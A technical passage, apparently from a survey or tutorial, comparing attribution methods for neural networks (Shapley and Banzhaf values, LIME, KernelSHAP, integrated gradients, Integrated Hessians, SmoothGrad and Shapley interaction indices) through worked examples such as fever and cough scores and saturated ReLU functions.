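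The Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight. With ten inputs, the empty set's weight is 1/10 in the Shapley value but 1/512 in the Banzhaf value, which weights all sets equally. Most sets contain about half of the other inputs, so the Banzhaf value mainly reflects what an input adds to a half-masked image.

For the three players A, B and C from the earlier example, the Banzhaf values are 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75, and the Shapley values are 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33. The Banzhaf values add up to 26.25, but the three players together earn 25. Banzhaf values satisfy symmetry, additivity and the null player property, but generally not efficiency.

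The discrepancy comes entirely from the three-way interaction of −5. The Shapley value gives each input a third of it, and the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter, because the other two inputs are both present in a quarter of the sets. For a two-way interaction, both give each input half. Fever and cough therefore have a Banzhaf value of 1 each, the same as their Shapley values. If at most two inputs interact at once, LIME with coin-flip masks, equal weights and no penalty returns Shapley values.

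The difference grows with the size of the interaction. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over p superpixels, the detector needs all of them, and with a wide kernel each superpixel gets a score of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. They describe this as an even division of the importance, which it is, but for more than two superpixels the shares add up to less than 1. A superpixel that contains a single pixel of the shape also gets the same score as one that contains nearly all of it.

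LIME for text first draws the number of words to remove, so long and short texts are equally common among its samples. If the document is long and the kernel is wide, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula then gives a coefficient of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) to each of p words that must all be present for the prediction. The table compares the three rules.

| Inputs that must all be present | Image LIME, wide kernel | Text LIME, wide kernel | Shapley value |
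|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the ten superpixels together raise the output from 0 to 1, but their image LIME scores add up to 0.02. Only one mask in 1,024 keeps all ten, so a run with the default of 1,000 masks may not include any that make the detector output 1.

Another model in Mardaoui and Garreau's paper outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a review with all three words, the Shapley values are 0.67 for "food" and 0.17 for each of the other two. The text version of LIME with a wide kernel gives about 0.7 and 0.2. Occlusion gives all three words zero, since removing any one of them leaves the output at 1. In 100 runs with default settings on a review with 35 different words, LIME gave "food" the highest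 score, "about" and "everything" smaller ones, and the remaining words scores near zero. All of these methods except occlusion put the words in the same order, so the choice among them makes little practical difference here.

### The Shapley kernel

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression can return exact Shapley values for any model if one changes its settings. The method, KernelSHAP, uses a squared loss with no penalty and gives a mask that keeps k of the n inputs the weight

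π(k) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k inputs. With four inputs, the weights are 0.25 for masks that keep one input, 0.125 for those that keep two, and 0.25 for those that keep three. A mask that keeps a single input thus counts as much as a mask that removes a single input. This is a large departure from LIME's kernel, where weights decrease steadily with distance from the original.

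For the masks that keep nothing or everything, the formula divides by zero, and the weight is infinite. In practice, this means that the surrogate has to match the network exactly at both ends:

- w₀ = v(∅), the output for the baseline
- w₁ + … + wₙ = v(all inputs) − v(∅)

The second condition is efficiency, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Software can use the two equations to eliminate two of the unknowns and so avoid computing with infinite weights.

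The example with players A, B and C shows why the fitted coefficients are Shapley values. With three inputs, the kernel gives the same weight, 1/3, to each of the six masks that keep one or two inputs. A's coefficient minus B's depends only on the masks that keep exactly one of the two. Without C, the value is 7 for A and 11 for B, a difference of −4. With C, the values are 21 and 23, a difference of −2. Because the weights are equal, least squares sets A's coefficient minus B's to the average, −3. In the same way, B's coefficient minus C's is −3. The three coefficients must add up to 25, so they are 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33, which are the Shapley values.

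The same argument works for any number of inputs. There are C(n − 2, k − 1) masks that keep k inputs including i but not j, and multiplying this count by π(k) gives 1/n for every k. The gap between i and j is therefore the average difference between having i and having j, with equal weight for every size of the set of other inputs present. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives the same average. LIME's coefficients and the Shapley values therefore have the same gaps, so they are identical if their totals are also equal.

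Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's usual kernel and penalty are heuristic and do not generally give Shapley values. They prove that any linear attribution method whose scores differ from Shapley values must violate local accuracy or a second property, consistency. Consistency means that an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every case. In the calculation for fever and cough, LIME satisfies consistency because its coefficient is an average of marginal contributions with fixed positive weights, but it violates local accuracy.

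Using Shapley values does not make the surrogate describe the network better for masks between the baseline and the patient. In the fever and cough example, the network outputs 0 with neither symptom, 5 with either one alone and 2 with both, while KernelSHAP's surrogate outputs 0, 1 and 2. The surrogate is exact for the baseline and the patient but off by 4 for each single symptom. LIME with equal weights also gives each symptom a score of 1, but its surrogate outputs 2 for the baseline instead of 0, and it is off by 2 for every mask.

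The theorem requires the outputs for all 2ⁿ masks. With a random sample of masks, KernelSHAP only estimates the Shapley values, but the second constraint still ensures that its scores add up to the correct total.

### Tests on decision trees and on people

Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling and the public LIME software on two decision trees. One tree used all 10 of its inputs, and the other used 3 of its 100. For each tree, they explained a single prediction and tracked one input's score as the number of model calls increased. They ran every method 200 times at each number of calls and plotted the 10th to 90th percentile range of the scores.

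KernelSHAP needed fewer model calls than sampling to reach a given accuracy. Its regression included a form of the Lasso, although the theorem allows no penalty. The advantage over sampling was greatest with this kind of penalty. LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values, and more masks would not remove the difference because LIME's coefficients converge to a different quantity.

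The advantage over sampling is harder to generalise to deep networks, because the comparison used only two trees and one input from each. The sampling method also estimated each input's score separately, rather than saving model calls by following whole orders and pairing them.

The study with people instead tested which scores seem right to someone who understands the model. Lundberg and Lee recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirty people divided the credit for the sickness score, and 52 divided the three men's earnings. The most common answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to the scores from LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a network.

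The result supports efficiency more than it supports Shapley's way of averaging. Participants had a fixed amount to divide, which favours methods whose scores add up to that amount. Fever and cough play identical roles, so any method that treats them equally and divides the full score of 2 gives 1 to each. The three men's Banzhaf values equal their Shapley values because the third man never affects the total, which leaves only a two-way interaction between the other two. Shapley and Banzhaf values begin to differ when three inputs interact, and neither story includes such an interaction.

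The participants also knew the complete rule behind each output, whereas people who explain a deep network do not. Those people usually want to know what the network would do with other inputs, or whether it relies on something it shouldn't. Agreement about how to share $5 among three men is weak evidence that Shapley values would help answer either question.

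## What do these methods register that gradients miss?

Gradients take only a single backward pass, so they cost far less than Shapley values or LIME scores. For input i, with the other inputs held fixed, the gradient is the limit of

[f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xₙ)] / h

as the step h shrinks to zero. Switching an input off is usually a large step, and the slope at the starting point reliably predicts its effect only if the function is a straight line all the way to the baseline. For two inputs that change together, the slopes predict the sum of two separate effects, which leaves out any interaction.

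### Large steps and joint changes

Gradients can miss the effect of a large change in input, even in a network with only one input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the whole output of 1 comes from this input. Occlusion gives the correct score because replacing 2 with a baseline of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

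With two inputs, occlusion can fail as well, as it did for "1 OR 1". Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network that computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to its baseline of 0 leaves the output at 1, and setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Shrikumar et al. call this saturation, since either input alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum. The gradient and the occlusion score are both 0 for each input.

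Shapley values give each input 0.5, because each comes first in half of the orders, and the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 while the second adds nothing. If LIME fits all four masks, with weights 1, a, a and a² as in the fever and cough example, the weighted average output is 1 with x₁ kept and 1/(1 + a) without it. LIME's score for x₁ is the difference, a/(1 + a).

| Method | Score of each input |
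|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 |
| LIME, a = 0.1 | 0.09 |
| LIME, a = 0.5 | 0.33 |
| LIME, a = 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 |

With a narrow kernel, LIME is nearly as blind to saturation as the gradient.

Gradients can also exaggerate an input's effect. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value gives a score called gradient times input, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order estimate of the change in output from setting the input to zero. Shrikumar and her co-authors test it on a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.1 the gradient is 1, so the score is 10.1, but actually setting the input to zero changes the output by only 0.1. Just below x = 10, the score and the true change are both 0.

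### Averaging the gradient along a path

Both failures come from using the slope at a single point. Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

score of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

In the saturated network, both inputs grow together from 0 to 1. The slope for each is 1 until they reach 0.5, then 0, so the average slope is 0.5, the same as the Shapley value. Like Shapley values, the scores always satisfy efficiency. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 points on the line are enough in practice. Each point takes one model call and a backward pass, and the number of points does not have to grow with the number of inputs.

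It is therefore too broad to say that gradient methods miss interactions. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) makes a claim of this kind, that gradient-based methods are generally unable to capture conflicts between features accurately. The two symptoms are a counterexample. If fever (F) and cough (C) can take any value between 0 and 1, the simplest formula that fits the four sickness scores is

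5F + 5C − 8FC

The slope for fever is 5 − 8C, so it falls from +5 without a cough to −3 with one. With both symptoms present, the plain gradient is −3 for each, which includes the full interaction, as occlusion does. Integrated gradients averages the slope 5 − 8α along its path, which gives each symptom a score of 1, equal to its Shapley value.

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that integrated gradients equals the Shapley value for multilinear functions, in which no input is raised to a power above one, and for sums of smooth functions of one input each. For other functions, the two methods can disagree even about the sign of a score. The formula 5F + 5C − 8FC² gives the same output as the first formula for all four masks, so the Shapley values are still 1 and 1. Integrated gradients gives 2.33 to fever and −0.33 to cough, because it also depends on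 the output at values between 0 and 1, such as C = 0.5.

### Two ways to divide a joint effect

The function x₁ · x₂² is a simple example of the difference. At (1, 1), the output is 1, and setting either input to its baseline of 0 reduces the output to 0.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
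| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both divide up the full joint effect, but integrated gradients gives more to the input with the larger exponent. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) defends this as more equitable, using the more extreme case of x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ with both inputs at 2, where integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and the Shapley value gives it half. That view is reasonable if the inputs can rise gradually, like doses of a drug, but weaker for words, which are either in a sentence or not. Removing either factor makes the output zero, so the two play identical roles when inputs can only be present or absent.

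Integrated gradients is closely related to the Shapley value. It corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 for quantities that vary continuously. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain the connection by dividing each input's change from the baseline into m equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. Each step's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over random orderings of all the steps. As m increases, almost every ordering changes the inputs roughly in proportion, so the path it follows approaches the straight line from the baseline to the input. For a smooth function, the sum of the Shapley values for an input's steps then approaches its integrated gradient.

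For x₁ · x₂² with m steps per input, the score of x₁ is 1/3 + 1/(6m). A single step gives the ordinary Shapley value, 1/2. The score falls to 0.42 with two steps and 0.35 with ten, and it approaches 1/3 as m grows.

The choice of path also affects which inputs the network processes. For a photograph with a black baseline, integrated gradients uses darker versions of the whole picture, while Shapley value sampling uses mixtures of original and black pixels. Sundararajan and his co-authors speculate that such mixtures, which may be unlike anything in the training data, produce misleading scores.

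Integrated gradients can still overlook an input that the output depends on. Sundararajan and his co-authors give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0. Setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the Shapley value gives each 1/2. On the straight line from the baseline, x₂ is always three times x₁, so x₁ is the smaller and the slope for x₂ is 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ the whole output and x₂ nothing. Sundararajan and his co-authors call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, and one can defend theirs by regarding x₁ as the input that limits the output. But the zero for x₂ does not mean that x₂ can be removed without changing the output.

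An input's integrated gradient can also jump after a small change. If x₁ rises from 2.9 to 3.1 while x₂ stays at 3, the output rises from 2.9 to 3, but the integrated gradient of x₁ falls from 2.9 to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller input. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 1.45 to 1.5. Sundararajan and Najmi use a similar example with inputs of 5 and 1, for which they report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. By their own definition, both should be 0.5, since the minimum is 0 whenever either input is off.

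They also show why the axioms do not determine a single rule. Only one rule satisfies Shapley's properties when each input is either on or off, but infinitely many do when inputs can take values in between. Choosing one requires further properties. The Shapley value has demand monotonicity, which means that raising an input cannot lower its score if the function never decreases in that input. The jump above violates this property. Integrated gradients instead has proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs' values.

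### Comparing the methods term by term

A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms, each a constant multiplied by powers of the inputs' distances from a starting point. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) use this expansion to express fourteen methods as different rules for dividing the same terms. A term with only one input is an independent effect, and a term with several is part of their interaction.

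Sundararajan and Najmi's other example, the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1) with a baseline of 0, can be divided between the two inputs by hand. The table shows how much of each term goes to x₁.

| Term | Value | Shapley value | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 375 |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 37.5 | 50 | 75 | 150 |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
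| x₂³ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 216 | 170 | 180 | 215 | 540 |

The Shapley value divides each joint term equally between the inputs, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds of 3x₁²x₂ and one third of 3x₁x₂². The integrated gradients scores are 180 for x₁ and 36 for x₂, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs. Occlusion counts each joint term twice, as it did for fever and cough.

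Gradient times input multiplies each term by the exponent of x₁ but, unlike integrated gradients, doesn't divide by the sum of the exponents. Deng and her co-authors instead describe it as a single first-order term that ignores interactions. This is correct for an expansion that starts from the input being explained, as in their earlier paper, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021). But the 2023 paper defines interactions using an expansion from the baseline, and in that expansion gradient times input includes the joint terms but counts them too many times.

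The 2023 paper also proves that the interaction measured with masks equals the sum of all Taylor terms that contain exactly those inputs. For the cube, the four masks give 216 − 125 − 1 + 0 = 90, which is 75 + 15. The masked outputs determine the total of 90 but not the two terms that make it up, so the Shapley value splits it equally and gives each input 45. Integrated gradients also uses the slopes between the baseline and the input, and divides the 90 into 55 and 35.

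Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution: an independent effect should go entirely to its own input, an interaction should go only to the inputs involved, and the shares should add up to the whole interaction. Occlusion violates the third. The Shapley value and integrated gradients satisfy all three, so these principles can't be used to choose between them. The analysis requires derivatives of every order, which networks built from ReLU units (units that output max(0, x)) do not have at their kinks, so the paper substitutes a smooth approximation. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross measured how far the methods differ on trained networks in 2019.

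### Integrated Hessians

Gradient methods can score pairs of inputs as well as single ones. The slope for fever depends on cough, and a second derivative measures how strongly. A table of these second derivatives for all pairs is called a Hessian. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives input i a score, and the second measures how much input j contributes to that score. For two different inputs the result is

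Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫∫ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

where α and β both run from 0 to 1 and the second derivative is the one at x′ + αβ(x − x′). All the entries Γᵢⱼ, including those for an input with itself, add up to the output minus the baseline output.

For 5F + 5C − 8FC, the second derivative is −8 everywhere and αβ averages 1/4, so the entries for fever with cough and cough with fever are both −2. Each symptom's entry with itself is its integrated gradient of 1 minus −2, which is 3, and the four entries add up to 2. Janizek and his co-authors call an input's entry with itself its main effect after its interactions are subtracted. But each symptom on its own raises the sickness score by 5, and the interaction measured with masks is −8, twice the −4 sum of the two cross entries. The cross entries have the right sign, but half of the interaction stays in the main effects, so the sizes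 of the entries are not directly comparable with those from interaction indices based on masks.

Networks with ReLU units need an extra step because they consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The saturated network above has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, yet its Hessian is zero at every point off the kink. Janizek and his co-authors replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve whose setting β controls how closely it follows the kink, without retraining the network. For a network with one layer, their proven bound on the number of points needed along the path grows with the square of β. A smaller β therefore needs less computation, but the function being explained differs more from the original network.

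The Integrated Hessians paper compares the method's running time with that of a sampled interaction index based on Shapley values. With few inputs, Integrated Hessians was slower than the existing methods. With 500 inputs, the sampled index did not finish, and the paper estimates that it would need 1,000 hours to score all pairs for 1,000 examples, even with only 200 samples. The accuracy results are less clear. On simulated data with known interactions, the paper's text ranks Integrated Hessians above every other method, but the caption to one of the results makes an exception for the sampled index.

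Their transformer example uses the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer (the type of network behind most current language models), classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network trained from scratch classified the same sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its strongest interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions fit the two predictions, so a gradient method detected negation, a standard example of an interaction, though one sentence cannot establish how reliably it does so.

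### Adding noise instead of switching inputs off

SmoothGrad also goes beyond a single point by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove that with Gaussian noise its scores converge to those of a version of LIME called C-LIME, which draws the same noisy inputs, runs the network on them and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficient for an input converges to the covariance between that input and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. Stein's lemma shows that, for Gaussian noise, this equals the average slope.

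The result does not apply to LIME for words or superpixels. C-LIME shifts each input slightly around its current value instead of replacing it with a baseline, weights all samples equally, and does not select a short list of inputs. As these shifts shrink, C-LIME approaches the gradient of a smooth function, whereas standard LIME with a narrow kernel approaches scores based on switching off one input at a time.

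In the saturated network, the slope is 1 where x₁ + x₂ is below 1, and 0 elsewhere. Each input's SmoothGrad score is therefore the probability that the noise lowers the sum from 2 to below 1. For noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, this probability is practically 0, about 0.08 and about 0.24. C-LIME converges to the same numbers. The noise level plays the same role as LIME's kernel width, and both methods miss the joint effect when the noise is small.

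The two methods do differ in how many samples they need. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad converged faster. This is expected, because each gradient SmoothGrad samples contains a slope for every input, while each model output C-LIME samples is only one number.

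### When the methods agree, and what a gradient is for

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compared occlusion with four methods that pass information back through the network: gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. They asked whether the scores of any set of inputs add up to the change in output from removing that set. All five methods pass this test for sets of every size only if the network behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same scores. Some pairs of methods also agree on some nonlinear networks. For example, layer-wise relevance propagation is the same as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs.

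For other networks, Ancona and colleagues tested how well each method's scores predict the effect of removing several inputs together. They removed 100 random sets of each size from an input, correlated the resulting changes in output with the summed scores, and averaged over about a thousand examples per dataset. A shallow text classifier behaved almost linearly, and all the methods agreed. On the other networks, occlusion was best for very small sets but got worse as the sets grew, so they recommend integrated gradients and similar methods for joint effects. In one image of a handwritten digit, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. A gradient method can therefore capture joint effects better than a method that removes inputs one at a time. On a large photograph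 classifier, however, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether an input raised or lowered the output.

A plain gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, not the effect of removing it. Ancona and his co-authors illustrate the difference with a model of someone's capital in ten years, which is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000. The gradients and the contributions are both correct, yet they rank the investments in opposite orders, even though the model is linear and has no interactions.

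By the same reasoning, a gradient of 0 in the saturated network correctly predicts that a small change to either input will leave the output at 1. It is wrong only if read as the inputs' contribution to the output. Sometimes the effect of small changes is what matters. For example, an attacker who wants to change a photograph's label while altering the photograph as little as possible needs to know which pixels the output is most sensitive to near the original image, and an average over half-masked images could identify the wrong ones.

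## Can one score per input reveal an interaction?

Fever's Shapley value of 1 is its own effect of 5 plus half of an interaction of −8. A symptom that always added 1 to the sickness score, whatever else the patient had, would also get a Shapley value of 1. A reader who sees only the Shapley value therefore cannot tell whether it includes an interaction.

A few functions of two inputs illustrate the problem. An either-or function outputs 1 if at least one input is present, and an exclusive-or function outputs 1 if exactly one is present. The table compares both with functions whose inputs don't interact.

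| Function | Neither | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both | Interaction | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIME with equal weights on all four masks gives the same scores. The first three functions have identical scores, although their interactions are zero, negative and positive. Exclusive-or is a worse case, because switching either input always changes the output, yet both inputs get the same score as inputs that a model ignores.

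Averaging differently wouldn't help, because any scores that satisfy efficiency and symmetry must divide the total change in output equally between two interchangeable inputs. Each input therefore gets 0.5 in the first three rows and 0 in the last two.

With unequal weights, LIME's scores for the either-or function move away from 0.5, as they did for the saturated network, which has the same four outputs. At a = 0.5, each input scores 1/3, but the inputs of the additive function x₁/3 + x₂/3 get the same scores. LIME's surrogate is also additive, so running LIME on the surrogate without a penalty would return the same coefficients. Every set of LIME scores is therefore consistent with a model that has no interactions.

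The model outputs used to compute the scores contain some evidence of interactions. In Shapley value sampling, x₁ in the exclusive-or function changes the output by +1 in half of the orders and by −1 in the other half, but averaging hides this variation. With LIME, the same outputs can be refitted at two kernel widths. An additive model gives identical coefficients at both, so if the coefficients change and the fit used no penalty, there is an interaction. Neither check requires extra model calls. However, they show only that x₁ interacts with something, which in a sentence of twenty words could be any of the other nineteen or several of them together. Finding out which inputs interact requires scores for groups of inputs.

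Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove a general version of this limit for Shapley values that fill in missing inputs with values likely given the rest. Every hypothesis about a class of models can be settled from such values only if no model in the class has interactions. As a practical test, they propose training a generalised additive model, a sum of one curve per input, on the same data. If it performs as well as the network, Shapley values are probably a fair description of the network; if it performs much worse, as in their experiment on classifying birds in photographs, they probably are not. However, a network can reach the same accuracy as an additive model while relying on interactions, so checking whether the additive model reproduces the network's individual predictions is a stronger test.

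### Möbius coefficients

The argument that Shapley's four properties allow only one rule began by splitting v into one term per group of inputs. These terms are the Möbius coefficients, which game theorists also call Harsanyi dividends. The coefficient of a group S is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where T runs over every set inside S, including the empty set and S itself. For a pair, this is the four-term interaction, with only the baseline around it. For the three players A, B and C, whose values are 7, 11 and 14 alone, 18, 21 and 23 in pairs and 25 together, the three-way coefficient is

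25 − 18 − 21 − 23 + 7 + 11 + 14 − 0 = −5.

The other coefficients are 7, 11 and 14 for the single players, 0 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and −2 for B and C. All seven add up to 25. Adding the coefficients of every group inside S gives v(S), so the coefficients contain the same information as the outputs for all 2ⁿ masks.

The equal shares that make up a Shapley value can now be written as one formula:

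φᵢ = Σ a(S) / |S|, over all groups S that contain i

Enouen and Liu recommend that newcomers start from this formula instead of the usual one with factorials. It gives player B a score of 11 + 0/2 − 2/2 − 5/3 = 8.33. It also shows why the coefficients can't be recovered from the score, since countless combinations of them give 8.33.

One could report all the coefficients, but ten inputs have 1,023 of them, not counting the empty set. Reporting them all would be more practical if most were close to zero. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, computed them for small image classifiers, using a limited number of patches per image as inputs. About 22 interactions per image had a considerable effect for handwritten digits, and about 46 for small colour photographs.

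These counts depend on the kind of interaction one allows. A Möbius coefficient describes an effect that appears only when every member of a group is present, such as the eye, nose and mouth of a dog. This suits functions that need all their inputs, but it can take many terms to describe a function that needs only one of them. For example, a function that outputs 1 when at least one of its ten inputs is present has 1,023 nonzero coefficients, +1 for every group of odd size and −1 for every nonempty group of even size. Cheng and colleagues therefore split the output into two parts and describe the second with "or" interactions, which take effect when any member is present. The function above then needs only one term. The outputs don't determine this split, so the method searches for the one with the sparsest interactions. A short list of interactions found this way is one possible compact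 description of the network's outputs.

### Interaction indices

An interaction index is a compromise between n scores, one per input, and 2ⁿ coefficients, one per group of inputs. It scores every group up to a chosen size, called the order, so an index of order 2 scores single inputs and pairs. Interactions among three or more inputs then have no score of their own, and it is difficult to decide how to account for them.

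Shapley's properties can be extended to groups of inputs. Additivity and symmetry carry over, any group that contains a null player scores zero, and efficiency requires the scores of all groups to add up to the output minus the baseline output. These properties allow only one scoring rule for single inputs but many for groups. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice of a unique extension as an open research question. The main candidates all keep additivity, symmetry and the null player property, but differ in their other properties.

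**The Shapley interaction index**, which Grabisch and Roubens published in 1999, averages the interaction of a pair over different sets T of other inputs that are kept throughout. Every size of T has the same total weight, as in the Shapley value. For a group S of any size, it is

I(S) = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S(T)

where Δ_S(T) is the group's interaction when the inputs in T are present, which for a pair is the four-term difference with T kept in every term. The rule that singles out this index is recursion: the score of a pair equals the first input's Shapley value when the second is always present, minus its Shapley value when the second is always absent. The price is efficiency. Fever and cough score 1 each and −8 as a pair, which adds up to −6 instead of 2.

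**n-Shapley values** make the scores add up to the correct total. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) keeps the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups and corrects the scores of the smaller ones. At order 2, each input's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the scores of all pairs that include it. Fever then gets 1 − (−8)/2 = 5, which is its own effect, and the scores add up to the total, 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. Higher orders need further corrections, whose sizes come from the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence in mathematics. When the order equals the number of inputs, the scores are the Möbius coefficients.

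**The Shapley-Taylor index** is designed to satisfy efficiency, but not recursion. Dhamdhere and colleagues add a rule called interaction distribution, which forbids assigning any part of a larger interaction to a group smaller than the chosen order. An index of order 2 therefore scores a single input by how much the output changes when only that input is added to the baseline. It divides an interaction among three or more inputs equally among all the pairs within it.

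**Faith-Shap** starts from regression. KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate, and Faith-Shap adds a term for every pair:

g(z) = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

It uses the same weights as KernelSHAP and must also match the model's output exactly on the baseline and the full input. The scores are the fitted coefficients. It keeps the efficiency axiom but replaces the recursion and interaction distribution axioms with the requirement that the scores give the best weighted fit to the outputs on all masks.

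| Index | Do the scores add up to the output? | What makes the rule unique |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | No | Recursion |
| n-Shapley values | Yes | Built from the Shapley interaction index, with smaller groups corrected |
| Shapley-Taylor index | Yes | Interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Best weighted fit |

For fever and cough, the last three all give 5, 5 and −8. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that all three recover the interactions exactly whenever the order is at least the number of inputs in the model's largest interaction.

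### Three inputs that work only together

The simplest such case is a function that outputs 1 when all three of its inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is the three-way one, which is 1, and an index of order 2 has no term for three-way interactions. The table gives the scores for this function and three others. In all four, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3.

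| Function of three inputs | Shapley-Taylor: single, pair | Faith-Shap and n-Shapley: single, pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |
| 1 if any one is present | 1, −2/3 | 5/6, −1/2 |
| 1 if any two are present | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| 1 only if all three are present | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 |

In the last row, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each single input 0, which is right in that no input does anything alone. It gives each pair 1/3, although no pair does anything alone either. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give each pair 1/2 and each single input −1/6. The negative scores offset the pair scores, which add up to 1.5. No input ever lowers the output, although a reader could easily take −1/6 to mean that it does.

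Faith-Shap's scores make more sense as a prediction of the outputs. They predict −1/6 with one input present and 1/6 with two, while the true output is 0 for both. The Shapley-Taylor scores predict 0 with one input and 1/3 with two. Faith-Shap's largest error is half that of Shapley-Taylor, but its predictions are wrong for more masks.

The table also shows that pair scores, like single-input scores, can be identical for functions with different interactions. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values are the same for "any two are enough" as for a plain average, which has no interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider it a serious fault of the Shapley interaction index that it gives pairs a score of zero in majority functions like "any two are enough". But their own index gives identical scores to that function and "all three are needed". Enouen and Liu prove that Faith-Shap, at any order, blurs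 interactions among more inputs than that order.

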